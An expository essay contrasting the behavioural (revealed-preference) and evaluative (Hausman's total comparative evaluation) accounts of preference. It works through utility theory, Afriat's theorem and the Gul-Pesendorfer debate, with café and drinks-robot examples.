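# Revealed Preference and Comparative Evaluation: Two Accounts of What a Preference Is

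## What an ordering, a utility function and a reward function are

A preference is a comparison, in that an agent prefers one thing to another. Economists use preferences to predict what people will buy, moral philosophers use them in theories of what makes a life go well, and computer scientists use them to specify what a program should aim for. These fields share most of the mathematics, but not an account of what a preference is.

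Suppose Ana picks coffee at a café that offers coffee and tea. Someone who says that she prefers coffee might mean only that she picks it, or would pick it, when she can have either. Or they might mean that she rates coffee above tea, and that this rating is part of why she picked it. If the preference is a rating, her pick is evidence of it and can mislead, but if the preference is just the picking, the pick isn't evidence of anything further.

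In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher of economics Hausman (2012) distinguishes four concepts that the English word "preference" can express. A dog that prefers ground beef enjoys it more. A politician who prefers a policy judges it better. A hiring rule that gives preference to some applicants favours them. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad is asking her to choose.

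There is a long dispute about whether preferences are choices or judgements. The behavioural account is the view that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in actual or possible choices. The economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to define preference by choice alone. On the evaluative account, a preference is the agent's own comparative evaluation of alternatives, which helps cause choice. Hausman takes the preferences in economics to be "total comparative evaluations", rankings by everything the agent considers relevant to the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, while the behavioural reading is popular among economists.

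### Menus, choice rules and orderings

A menu is the set of options open to an agent on one occasion. Ana's menu was {coffee, tea}. A choice rule maps menus, or situations generally, to what the agent chooses. It doesn't specify how the choice is produced, so an agent that follows a printed table and one that deliberates for a week can have the same choice rule.

An ordering starts from one relation, weak preference. Write A ≽ B for "the agent either prefers A to B or is indifferent between them". Two more relations follow from it:

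- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- Indifference, A ~ B: A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

A preference ordering is a ranking of options by weak preference (≽) that is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

If preferences are choices, they are complete as long as the agent has to do something, but if they are judgements, they can have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She would choose if forced to, but it is not obvious that she had a ranking beforehand.

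The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea, tea to water, and water to coffee. She has a coffee and pays a cent to swap it for water, another cent to swap the water for tea, and a third to swap the tea for coffee. She now has her coffee back and is three cents poorer. The argument relies on the assumption that she is willing to pay something for every swap, whatever she has already paid, and critics can reject that assumption.

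Indifference, at least, is not always transitive in real people. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee stand in a row, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste one grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

Every ordering yields a choice rule, "choose a top-ranked option from the menu", but not every choice rule comes from an ordering. For example, no ordering produces a rule that selects only coffee from {coffee, tea} and only tea from {coffee, tea, water}. The first choice requires coffee to rank above tea, and then tea can't be top-ranked on any menu that includes coffee.

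### Ordinal utility

Let Ana's ordering be coffee ≻ tea ≻ water. A utility function u represents this ordering if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Assigning 3 to coffee, 2 to tea and 1 to water does this, and so does assigning them 100, 5 and 0. Economists call such a function ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters. The drop from 100 to 5 does not mean that Ana likes coffee much more than tea.

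*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman's 2023 chapter, illustrates the construction with a simple example. Jill writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Completeness ensures that every option has a row, and transitivity ensures that no option needs more than one. A utility function is then any assignment of numbers that gives higher rows higher numbers and options on the same row the same number. For example, each option can be assigned the number of options it is at least as good as.

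For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. This is a simple representation theorem, a proof that choices or rankings which meet stated conditions can be described as maximizing some function. When the set is infinite, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. Suppose Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties, and both vary continuously. Each of the uncountably many levels of efficiency would need its own separate interval of the number line, but the line has room for only countably many. Economists exclude such cases by also requiring the ranking to be continuous.

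Ordinal utility marks an option's place in a ranking, so saying "Ana picked coffee because it has more utility for her" only repeats that she ranks coffee higher. Some of the early utilitarians instead thought of utility as a sensation.

### What gambles add

Ordinal numbers are not enough when a choice involves chance. Suppose Ana can have tea or a coin toss between coffee and water. If her utilities for coffee, tea and water are u = (3, 2, 1), the coin toss averages 2, the same as tea. If they are u = (100, 5, 0), it averages 50, ten times the figure for tea. Both functions rank the three drinks in the same order, but only the second ranks the coin toss above tea. Her ordering of the drinks doesn't determine which function is right.

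*2534 Lecture 2*, a set of University of Toronto notes on utility theory, makes the same point with a robot that fetches drinks. The chance that nobody has made coffee might be 2 per cent or 95 per cent. The robot runs a 5 per cent risk of damage in the coffee room and a 1 per cent risk at the juice machine. A ranking of outcomes alone does not determine where the robot should go.

The remedy, which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944, is to have the agent rank gambles as well. Offer Ana a choice between tea for certain and a lottery that pays coffee with probability p and water otherwise. Raise p until she is indifferent, and suppose that happens at p = 3/4. Set u(water) = 0 and u(coffee) = 1. Then

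u(tea) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we had chosen 1 and 5 instead, tea would have been 4. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory uses these figures in an example about holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff.) Once the two end values are chosen, all the others are fixed, and on every permitted scale the step from water to tea is three times the step from tea to coffee. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and units, but whichever of two temperature differences is larger in Celsius is also larger in Fahrenheit.

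So far this assumes that Ana values a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that the assumption follows from conditions on her ranking of lotteries. Besides completeness and transitivity, the conditions in outline are these:

- Continuity: if tea lies between coffee and water, some mixture of coffee and water is exactly as good as tea.
- Independence: if two lotteries differ in only one prize, the agent ranks them as she ranks those prizes.
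- Reduction: a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is as good as the simple lottery with the same overall odds.

To see them at work, give Ana an even chance of coffee or tea. She is indifferent between tea and the 3/4 lottery, so by independence that lottery can stand in for the tea. Her overall chance of coffee is now 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8, and by reduction only the overall odds count. The offer is therefore worth 7/8, which is also the average of 1 and 3/4. In general, if a lottery L yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

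U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and the agent ranks lotteries by this sum, their expected utility. Any other function that does the job has the form au + b with a greater than zero. This is cardinal utility.

Each of the conditions is open to dispute. Reduction excludes anyone who enjoys gambling for its own sake. Against continuity, Hausman gives the example of Arlo, who prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to slow fatal torture. Continuity implies that Arlo would accept some chance of torture, however tiny, to get $100 instead of $10. It is hard to see why refusing any such chance would make him irrational.

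Cardinal numbers also contain less information about feeling than they seem to. Two people can share Ana's ordering and her 3/4 even if one loves coffee and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Without further assumptions, comparing their utilities is meaningless.

### Reward functions, policies and optimizers

A reward function assigns numbers to a learning system's states or actions, and engineers use the numbers to train the system or to score it. Suppose the drinks robot gets 10 points for delivering a cup, loses 1 for each minute it takes and loses 50 if it damages itself. An undamaged robot scores 6 for a four-minute run if it delivers the cup and −4 if it doesn't. These totals put whole runs in order, much as a utility function would. But the economist derives the numbers from Ana's ordering, whereas the engineer chooses the numbers first and hopes the robot's behaviour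 will score well. The totals don't show whether the resulting order is in any sense the robot's own.

A policy is a system's mapping from situations to actions or to probabilities of actions, so it is a kind of choice rule, possibly a random one. A simple example is "If the battery is below one fifth, go to the charger; otherwise go to the coffee room." This policy assigns no points itself, though it might score fairly well on the reward function above.

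An optimizer is a system that selects actions to score highly on some function, or a system that some other process selected for scoring highly. The robot is an optimizer if it estimates the points for each route and takes the route with the highest estimate. It is also an optimizer if a learning algorithm adjusted its policy over many trials towards higher scores, even if the robot itself estimates nothing. A robot can meet either condition or both.

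### Utility as description and utility as computation

People use "utility function" in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can mean a function that an observer writes down to describe a system's choices, after finding that they meet the conditions above. It can also mean a function that the system itself computes in order to choose.

The lecture slides *Rational decisions* give an example of an agent that computes expected utilities to choose among three actions. Each action leads to various states with known probabilities and utilities. The first leads to states with utilities of 10, 20 and 5, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so its expected utility is 5 + 4 + 1.5 = 10.5. The other two have expected utilities of 20 and 17.5, so the agent takes the action with 20. A program that held only a stored instruction to take that action in that situation would behave the same way. The same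 utilities would describe its behaviour equally well, even though it computes no utilities.

The two uses also differ in whether a state's utility is one particular number. The first program stores a specific number for a state, say 20. An observer who only fits a function to choices could equally well assign that state 41, because doubling every utility and adding 1 describes the choices just as well. And if the program makes a mistake, such as using a wrong probability, the function that best fits its choices may not be the one it computes.

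Representation theorems are about how an agent can be described. The standard requirement is that agents maximize expected utility or act as if they did. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that an act can be rational by this standard even if the agent never used the theory to decide. Perhaps most people would even do better with simple rules of thumb than with the theory.

People also disagree about what the numbers stand for in a human being. Buchak's *Decision Theory* separates the question of whether preferences define an agent's utilities or merely help us discover them from the question of whether utility is a convenient bookkeeping device or something psychologically real, such as strength of desire. The mathematics is compatible with every answer. With a hand-written program, we can at least read the code. We can't do that for Ana, and it may not help much with a system whose inner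 workings came out of training.

### Preference, desire and welfare

Unlike a desire, a preference must compare options. If Ana wants both coffee and tea, we still don't know which she prefers. She can also prefer a Tuesday dental appointment to a Thursday one while wanting neither.

A preference is also not a judgement about one's own welfare. Hausman's example is Bonnie, who would enjoy an evening with her friends but stays home because she promised to babysit. In everyday speech, we would say she preferred to go out, while an economist would say that, given the promise, she preferred to stay home. Neither description implies that staying home was better for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences notes that people also choose out of concern for others, views about justice and loyalty to traditions, so a notion of preference that closely matches choice cannot match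 welfare equally closely. Likewise, a machine's ranking of outcomes does not by itself imply that anything can go well or badly for the machine.

Suppose the drinks robot fetches coffee whenever coffee and tea are both available. It may have preferences in the choice sense, for which the behavioural account requires only that its choices across many menus fit an ordering with coffee above tea. It may have preferences in the evaluative sense, which requires a state of the robot's own that rates coffee above tea and helps cause it to fetch coffee. Or it may have only a choice rule, either because its choices across a wider range of menus fit no ordering, or because they fit one but nothing in the robot evaluates the options.

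Those who take preferences to be states of mind usually attribute them to humans and perhaps to higher animals. They think the behaviour of machines, plants and institutions can merely be interpreted as choice from a ranking. Hausman, whose account is about human economic agents, is more cautious and allows that one may want to make different claims about the preferences of machines.

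## Preference as a pattern in choices

On the behavioural account, Ana's preference for coffee over tea is just a fact about what she picks or would pick. But some patterns of choice fit no ordering of the options, so anyone who holds this view has to say which patterns count as preferences. Economists worked out an answer between 1938 and 1971, mostly by thinking about consumer choice.

### What Samuelson wanted to remove

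By the 1930s many economists had stopped thinking of utility as a sensation. John Hicks and Roy Allen's 1934 theory used only a buyer's ranking of bundles of goods, plus the assumption that the more tea a buyer has already given up for coffee, the more coffee she wants in exchange for the next ounce of tea. In 1938 Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe this assumption, other than that it leads to plausible demand curves. He complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

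Samuelson started instead with purchases. An observer can see the prices a shopper faces and the basket she takes home, and he looked for a condition on those observations alone that would imply the usual results about demand. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, the main motive was probably that economists widely regarded utility as unmeasurable, which seemed to leave their subject on shaky foundations.

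It is unclear whether Samuelson also thought that there was nothing behind the purchases. Unlike the ordinal theory, his 1938 condition did not imply a certain symmetry between goods. Suppose the price of tea rises slightly and Ana gets just enough extra money to make up for it. According to the ordinal theory, her purchases of coffee change at the same rate as her purchases of tea would after a compensated rise in the price of coffee. As Beck recounts, Samuelson could not see that this gap mattered much, "particularly if we are willing to dispense with the utility concept". But in 1948 he was using purchases to trace out a buyer's indifference curves. By 1950 another economist had closed the gap, and Samuelson declared that he had always wanted a theory with all the implications of the ordinal one. Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that these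 contributions are consistent.

Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, thinks that Samuelson's supposed change of mind is largely a myth. On his reading, Samuelson tried out contrasting lines of research in 1936 and 1937 but advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938. The hostile remarks of early 1938 would then come from the end of a short phase. Later that year, in a passage that Wong quotes, Samuelson described his proposal as a "new postulational base" for a theory that kept all the elements of the old one, which sounds more like rebuilding the theory than rejecting it. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, adds that revealed preference was always a broad programme containing several quite different theories. In any case, someone who wants a theory that can be tested against purchases need not believe that preferences are purchases.

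### The axioms for a shopper

Suppose Ana buys coffee and tea by the ounce. When coffee is $1 an ounce and tea is $2, she buys one ounce of coffee and two of tea for $5, although two ounces of coffee and one of tea would have cost $4. When the prices are swapped, she buys two ounces of coffee and one of tea, again for $5, although her first bundle would now have cost $4. Each time, she buys more of the more expensive good and passes over the cheaper bundle.

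Economists say that a purchase reveals a preference for the bundle bought over every other bundle that the buyer could have afforded. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference prohibits direct reversals. If Ana buys x when she could have afforded a different bundle y, then on any occasion when she buys y, x must be out of her reach. In symbols, let p·x be the cost of bundle x at prices p. If she buys x at prices p and y at prices q, and x and y differ, then

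p·y ≤ p·x implies q·x > q·y.

Ana's two trips violate this. The first reveals a preference for (1, 2) over (2, 1), and the second reveals the opposite.

Ana may have changed her mind between trips, or bought the tea for a guest, so the violation doesn't show that she is confused. It only rules out that she had one unchanging ranking, on which more of both goods is better, and picked the best bundle she could afford each time. If she had, (1, 2) must have ranked above (2, 1) on the first trip, because otherwise she would have done better to buy (2, 1) and spend the spare dollar on a little more of each. By the same reasoning, her second choice would require (2, 1) to rank above (1, 2), which contradicts the first.

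The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so a longer cycle can satisfy it. Let the market also sell cocoa, and let Ana spend $2 on each of three trips:

| Trip | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa | Ana buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | an ounce of coffee |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | an ounce of tea |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | an ounce of cocoa |

On the first trip she could have bought an ounce of tea instead of coffee, on the second cocoa instead of tea, and on the third coffee instead of cocoa. No two trips form a reversal. For example, when she bought tea, she couldn't afford an ounce of coffee. But no ordering can put coffee above tea, tea above cocoa and cocoa above coffee.

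Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 added the condition that Samuelson's theory lacked by prohibiting such cycles of any length. With only two goods, the weak axiom already excludes them. If an agent's demand satisfies the strong axiom, some utility function generates that demand, and the symmetry between goods follows as well.

The strong axiom is a little too strict, however, because it doesn't allow for ties. Suppose both goods cost $1 an ounce, and Ana buys (2, 2) one day and (3, 1) the next. Each purchase reveals a preference for the bundle she bought over the other, so she violates the strong axiom. But someone indifferent between the two might easily do this. Economists therefore often use the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A purchase reveals a strict preference if the rejected bundle was strictly cheaper, and GARP prohibits only cycles that contain at least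 one strict preference. Ana's two bundles cost the same, so she satisfies GARP.

### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker's result is about a whole demand function, which specifies what an agent would buy at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has data that complete, but in 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about finite records of purchases and showed how to build a utility function from such a record.

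Say that a utility function fits a record if, on every trip, no affordable bundle has higher utility than the bundle bought. Without some further restriction this is too easy. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a constant function fits any record at all, since someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. So the theorem is about buyers who are never fully satisfied, in the sense that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that they rank higher. Let xᵗ be the bundle bought on trip t and pᵗ the prices on that trip. Then these four statements are equivalent:

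- Some preference ordering of a never-satisfied buyer fits the record.
- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of trips s and t.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the record.

In the third statement's inequalities, uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought on trip t, and the multiplier λᵗ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to the buyer on that trip. If another bundle would have cost a dollar less than the one she bought, its utility must be lower by at least λᵗ. Each trip therefore sets an upper limit on the utility of every other bundle.

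Take a new record. At prices (1, 1), Ana buys (2, 2) for $4, when (3, 0) would have cost $3. At prices (1, 2), she buys (3, 0) for $3, when (2, 2) would have cost $6. The first trip reveals a strict preference for (2, 2). The second reveals nothing about how the two compare, because she couldn't afford (2, 2), so the record satisfies GARP. Now let the utilities be u¹ = 2 and u² = 1, with both multipliers set to 1. Afriat's inequalities become

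u² ≤ u¹ + (3 − 4), that is, 1 ≤ 1,

u¹ ≤ u² + (6 − 3), that is, 2 ≤ 4,

and both hold.

To get from these numbers to a utility function for all bundles, take the lowest of the ceilings. For a bundle of a ounces of coffee and b ounces of tea, the first trip gives the ceiling 2 + (a + b − 4) and the second gives 1 + (a + 2b − 3). These simplify to a + b − 2 and a + 2b − 2. The first is never the larger, because b can't be negative, so

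U(a, b) = a + b − 2.

This is the utility function of someone who cares only about total weight, and it fits both trips. At equal prices, $4 buys four ounces however she divides it, so (2, 2) is as good as any other split. When tea costs twice as much as coffee, she gets the most ounces by buying only coffee. The method works in general because trip t puts a ceiling of at most uᵗ on the utility of any bundle she could afford on that trip, so none of them has higher utility than the bundle she bought.

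For the earlier record, in which Ana always bought more of the more expensive good, no such numbers exist. The inequalities would be u² ≤ u¹ − λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − λ². Adding them gives λ¹ + λ² ≤ 0, which is impossible because both multipliers must be positive.

The hard part of the proof is showing that GARP guarantees a solution. Dziewulski and colleagues do this by defining the numbers one after another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) proves the same step by induction. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the function an agent is maximizing from what the agent does, which is closely related to the economists' problem. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) credits the theorem to Diewert and Varian as well as Afriat.

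The theorem implies that if any preference ordering of a never-satisfied buyer fits a finite record of purchases, then so does a continuous, concave utility function. No such record could therefore be evidence that a buyer has such an ordering but not such a utility function. The theorem also means that economists can check GARP by linear programming, without searching through possible utility functions.

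More than one function can fit the same choices, though, even apart from rescaling. For example, U = a + 4 ln(b + 2) also fits Ana's two consistent trips. If she had $10 at prices (2, 1), she would spend it all on ten ounces of tea according to the first function, but would buy two ounces of coffee and six of tea according to the second. A behaviourist need not worry about which function is really Ana's, since each only summarises her choices. Where their predictions differ, what she buys or would buy determines which one fits.

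Records can also violate GARP slightly or badly. In 1973 Afriat suggested measuring this by how much money the buyer seems to waste. In the inconsistent record, Ana twice spent $5 when she could have had the other bundle for $4. If we count a bundle as strictly rejected only when it costs less than four fifths of what she spent, the contradiction disappears. By this measure, her purchases are 80 per cent efficient. Economists find the measure useful because it lets them treat a shopper as roughly maximizing something. If a preference is a pattern in choices, the measure also makes having a preference a matter of degree.

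### Choices from menus

The budgets of shoppers are a special kind of menu, infinite and determined by prices. Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Amartya Sen in 1971 studied choices from menus of any kind. Let C(S) be the options that an agent would be willing to take from menu S. There may be several if she is indifferent, but there must be at least one. The question is when C(S) always consists of the top-ranked options of some ordering. If the agent can face every finite menu, the answer is that two conditions must hold:

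- Contraction: if she would take an option from a menu, she would also take it from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- Expansion: if she would take either of two options from a menu, then from any larger menu she would take both or neither.

The choice rule in the previous section that selected coffee from {coffee, tea} and tea from {coffee, tea, water} violates contraction. Ana violates expansion if she would take either coffee or tea when those are the only drinks, but insists on coffee when water is also available. Arrow had a single condition that rules out both violations. When a menu shrinks and some of the options she would have taken remain, she takes exactly those.

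An ordering follows from these conditions on Ana's choices, with no assumptions about her mind. Here "x ranks at least as high as y" means that she would take x from {x, y}. The ranking is complete because she has to take something from every pair. For transitivity, suppose she would take coffee from {coffee, tea} and tea from {tea, water}. If she would take water from the full menu of all three, then by contraction she would also take it from {tea, water}. She would take tea from that pair too, so by expansion she would take tea from the full menu. If she would take tea from the full menu, the same argument shows that she would take coffee from it. She would therefore take coffee from the full menu in every case, and by contraction she would take it from {coffee, water}, as transitivity requires.

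The menu version also explains why a shopper needs the strong axiom and Arrow's agent doesn't. On her three trips, Ana never got to choose among an ounce of coffee, an ounce of tea and an ounce of cocoa, because her budget always excluded one of them. If she were offered a choice of all three, she would have to pick one, and whichever she picked, she would have already passed it over for one of the others when choosing from a pair. Her choices would then violate contraction. Arrow's agent faces menus of every size, so any cycle would lead to such a violation.

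Sen himself later argued that perfectly sensible people break contraction, for example out of politeness.

### Three claims under one name

Revealed preference is a name for at least three different things, which Beck separates carefully.

Revealed preference is a research programme that began with Samuelson's attempt to get rid of utility but ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Economists now use these tools mostly for prediction. They observe what people choose from some menus, estimate a utility function that fits those choices, and use it to predict choices from new menus.

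Another claim is that economists should use only data about choices as evidence. Beck finds this hard to defend if preferences are mental states, because brain scans, psychological experiments and people's own reports would then be relevant to what people prefer. Behavioural economists use such evidence for that reason.

The most contested claim is the behavioural account itself, which says that the preferences in economic models are patterns in choices. This behaviourism is much narrower than the older kind in psychology because it makes no claim about beliefs, pains or everyday preferences. An economist who holds it can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean that she likes red better, even though she uses "prefer" differently in her work.

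The programme's theorems establish when a pattern of choices can be described by an ordering, and they are true whether or not something in the agent's head produced the pattern. Hausman could use GARP to test whether a shopper's purchases reflect a stable evaluation, and a behaviourist could use it to test whether the shopper has preferences at all. The mathematics therefore doesn't imply the behavioural account, though the two often appear together in textbooks. The behavioural account does support the claim about evidence, since it makes some sense to look only at choices if a preference is nothing but a pattern in them.

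### The case for stopping at choice

Revealed preference approaches can look outdated now that economists put so much weight on causal inference and psychological realism, according to *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*. The Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote the best-known defence, "The Case for Mindless Economics" (circulated in 2005 and published in 2008), in response to critics who wanted to put more psychology and neuroscience into the theory of choice. According to Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, they hold that economic models of decisions should describe and predict what people choose without addressing the psychological causes. They treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms. For them, to say that someone prefers x to y is to say that she would choose x over y given the opportunity.

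A critic at Econlib (2006) thought the best part of Gul and Pesendorfer's paper was its observation that results about one subject can't contradict results about another. If economists use "preference" only for patterns in choice, a brain scan that shows Ana enjoying tea more than coffee can't refute the claim that she prefers coffee. This is a fair point, but it applies only to economists who actually use the word that way. Moscati reports the objection that Gul and Pesendorfer don't always do so themselves. Their 2001 model of temptation makes assumptions about preferences between situations that the agent could never choose.

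The philosopher Don Ross has defended them on different grounds. He argues that economics is mainly about markets, and that the choices that matter to it are the total demand and supply of large populations, in which individual quirks can be ignored. Moscati replies that economists have spent much of the last forty years building models of individual decisions, which Ross's account does not help us understand.

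In a 2009 book, the game theorist Ken Binmore warns against slipping from the technical use of "utility" back into the everyday one. He calls it a fallacy to say that someone chooses one option over another because its utility is higher. Economists assign the option a higher number because the person chooses it. In the market example, the utilities of 2 for (2, 2) and 1 for (3, 0) were derived from Ana's purchases, so they can't explain why she bought (2, 2). Binmore's warning is correct about any function built in Afriat's way, but it doesn't apply to a program that uses utilities to choose, because the program calculates them before it chooses.

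Christopher Clarke (2016) gives the account a more careful form. As Beck reports it, to say that someone prefers x to y is to say that she would choose x in certain circumstances in which y is available. "Preference" is then a technical term, so its different meaning in ordinary conversation is no objection. One standard objection to the account is that choices depend on what people believe about their options as well as on what they prefer. Defenders can respond by using the phrase "in certain circumstances" to allow for the agent's beliefs. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accordingly accepts a "limited mentalism", on which economists must describe options in a way that respects the agent's beliefs.

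The best reason to treat preferences as patterns in choices, even if the account also allows beliefs, is generality. Thoma (2021) develops this argument at length in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long deliberation. Psychologists disagree about the details but agree that people choose in different ways in different situations. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats, pigeons and non-human primates, whose psychology presumably differs a lot from ours. If a preference is a pattern in choices, the same theory covers all of these cases, requiring only that the agent respond consistently to what it believes or registers about its situation. The argument extends to firms, which have no single mind that could make an evaluation. According to Moscati, even the critics of Gul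 and Pesendorfer mostly confine their claims about mental states to models of individual people.

Thoma calls this "black-boxing" the causes of choice. She thinks it also lets economists avoid relying on psychological theories that may turn out to be wrong, and keeps the boundary between economics and psychology clear.

A defender of the mental-state view could accept some loss of generality in exchange for better explanations. If Ana's preference for coffee just is her choosing it, it is hard to see how the preference could cause the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that preferences can explain choices by unifying many of them under one pattern, without causing them. Thoma argues instead that the mental-state view loses more generality than it seems to. Suppose Ana drinks coffee on most mornings but tea before important meetings.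 To fit both choices to one ordering, a modeller has to describe her options in detail, as coffee on a day with no meeting, tea on a day with one, and so on. But on an ordinary Tuesday, Ana may simply want coffee, without having any attitude towards coffee-on-a-day-without-a-meeting. If preferences are mental states, the theory applies only where people have such finely specified attitudes, and Thoma thinks this excludes many sensible choices.

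Beck replies that the functional account, like the behavioural one, has the benefits of black-boxing. On the functional account, a preference is whatever state plays the preference role in producing behaviour. Different mechanisms might play that role in a person, a pigeon and a firm, and all three would have preferences. Nobody has to know how the mechanism works, so functionalists can also stay out of disputes in psychology, and economics doesn't have to become a branch of neuroscience.

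Thoma agrees that if having a preference only requires a state that plays the right role, the case for black-boxing is moot. But she objects that functionalists have in mind the role of an everyday desire, and everyday desires are for things like coffee, not for coffee on a day without a meeting. Beck sees no reason to take the role from everyday psychology when economic theory could specify it instead. The state that plays the role might then be the whole mechanism that leads Ana to choose coffee on most days and tea before meetings, including parts she isn't aware of and parts that are inactive on days without meetings.

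This reply seems to me-too the advantage of generality rather than refute it, and it comes with an extra commitment.

On the behavioural account, a consistent pattern of choices is enough for a preference, whatever produced it. A functionalist who says that a pigeon prefers one seed to another is also making a claim about what happens inside the pigeon, and that claim could be false even if every prediction about which seed the pigeon will choose is correct.

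Beck regards the commitment as an advantage because it makes preferences informative about causes. Suppose an economist observes Ana only on days without meetings and gives coffee a higher utility than tea on all days. This utility function adequately summarizes her choices so far, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism behind them, because that mechanism would lead her to choose tea before a meeting. The example works well against someone who identifies preferences with actual choices, but less well against Gul and Pesendorfer, Clarke or Thoma, who all count what Ana would choose as well as what she has chosen. They can also say that the function is wrong, since she would choose tea on the day of a meeting, without having to say what in Ana makes that true.

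## Preference as a total comparative evaluation

According to Hausman, Ana would choose tea on the morning of a meeting because she ranks tea above coffee for such mornings, and this ranking, together with her beliefs about the day ahead, causes her choice. Hausman developed the account in a 2012 book and restated it in 2023, after several critics had attacked it. He started from what economists assume when they use preferences to explain and predict choices, rather than from what people ordinarily mean by "prefer". He then asked what a preference would have to be for those assumptions to be even roughly true.

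### Five assumptions in economic practice

Textbooks usually present only completeness and transitivity as axioms, but Hausman finds three further assumptions in the way economists work:

- Context independence: whether the agent prefers x to y doesn't vary with the context or with what else is on the menu.
- Stability: her preferences stay largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
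- Choice determination: she never chooses an alternative when she knows she could have one that she prefers, and if she prefers one of the available alternatives to all the others, she chooses it.

He doesn't think any of the five assumptions is strictly true. People can't compare everything with everything, they change their minds, and they often settle for something good enough. But the assumptions can be nearly true in a limited setting. Someone shopping for a car may quickly rule out most models on price or reliability and then have a complete ranking of the few that remain, which holds steady until she buys one. The assumptions also narrow down what a preference could be, because it has to be the kind of thing that could satisfy all five, at least in an idealized agent. They don't define preference, though, since a person with gaps in her ranking still has preferences.

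Completeness and transitivity only make sense for something that compares alternatives, so preferences must be comparative, unlike wants.

Most of the remaining features of preference follow from choice determination. Suppose Ana knows that she can have coffee and prefers it to everything else she knows she can have. Choice determination implies that she takes it, without any further push from her conscience or willpower, so preferences must motivate. Now suppose that her preferences left out something that affects her choices, such as a promise to cut down on coffee. She might then prefer coffee and still choose tea, which choice determination rules out. Everything that affects her choices, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, must therefore already have affected her ranking. This is what Hausman means by "total".

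The assumption covers only alternatives the agent knows about. If Ana hasn't noticed that the café also sells cocoa, she may order coffee even though she would rather have cocoa. She chooses among the options she believes she has and ranks them as she understands them, which is why Hausman calls her ranking subjective.

Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. If his preference is to be context independent, it must be between complete states of the world that differ only in how many scoops he eats, rather than between numbers of scoops. Nobody has a full ranking of such states. Thoma counts this against treating preferences as mental states, whereas Hausman regards it as another idealization, harmless when the omitted details don't matter to the choice at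 hand.

The five assumptions do not limit what people can prefer. Someone who consistently sought out pain would satisfy them just as well as someone who consistently pursued her own interests.

### Total and partial rankings

A partial ranking compares options in one respect only. Suppose Jill's uncle is in hospital and she has a free evening. She could go to a concert, visit him, or phone him and then watch a film at home. She might rank these as follows:

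| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| By enjoyment | concert | phone call and film | visit |
| By duty | visit | phone call and film | concert |
| Total | phone call and film | visit | concert |

Jill phones her uncle. Her total ranking predicts this, given her beliefs and what she is able to do, but neither partial ranking does, because each has something else at the top. The total ranking needn't follow from the two partial rankings by any formula, and other considerations, such as the cost of the concert ticket, may also have affected it.

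A ranking is total if it takes into account everything that affects the person's choice, even if she made it carelessly. Jill may have settled on the phone call in two seconds and on a whim, without knowing that her uncle was longing for a visitor, and she might abandon her ranking if she thought about it for longer. Her ranking is still total because it includes everything that affects her choice.

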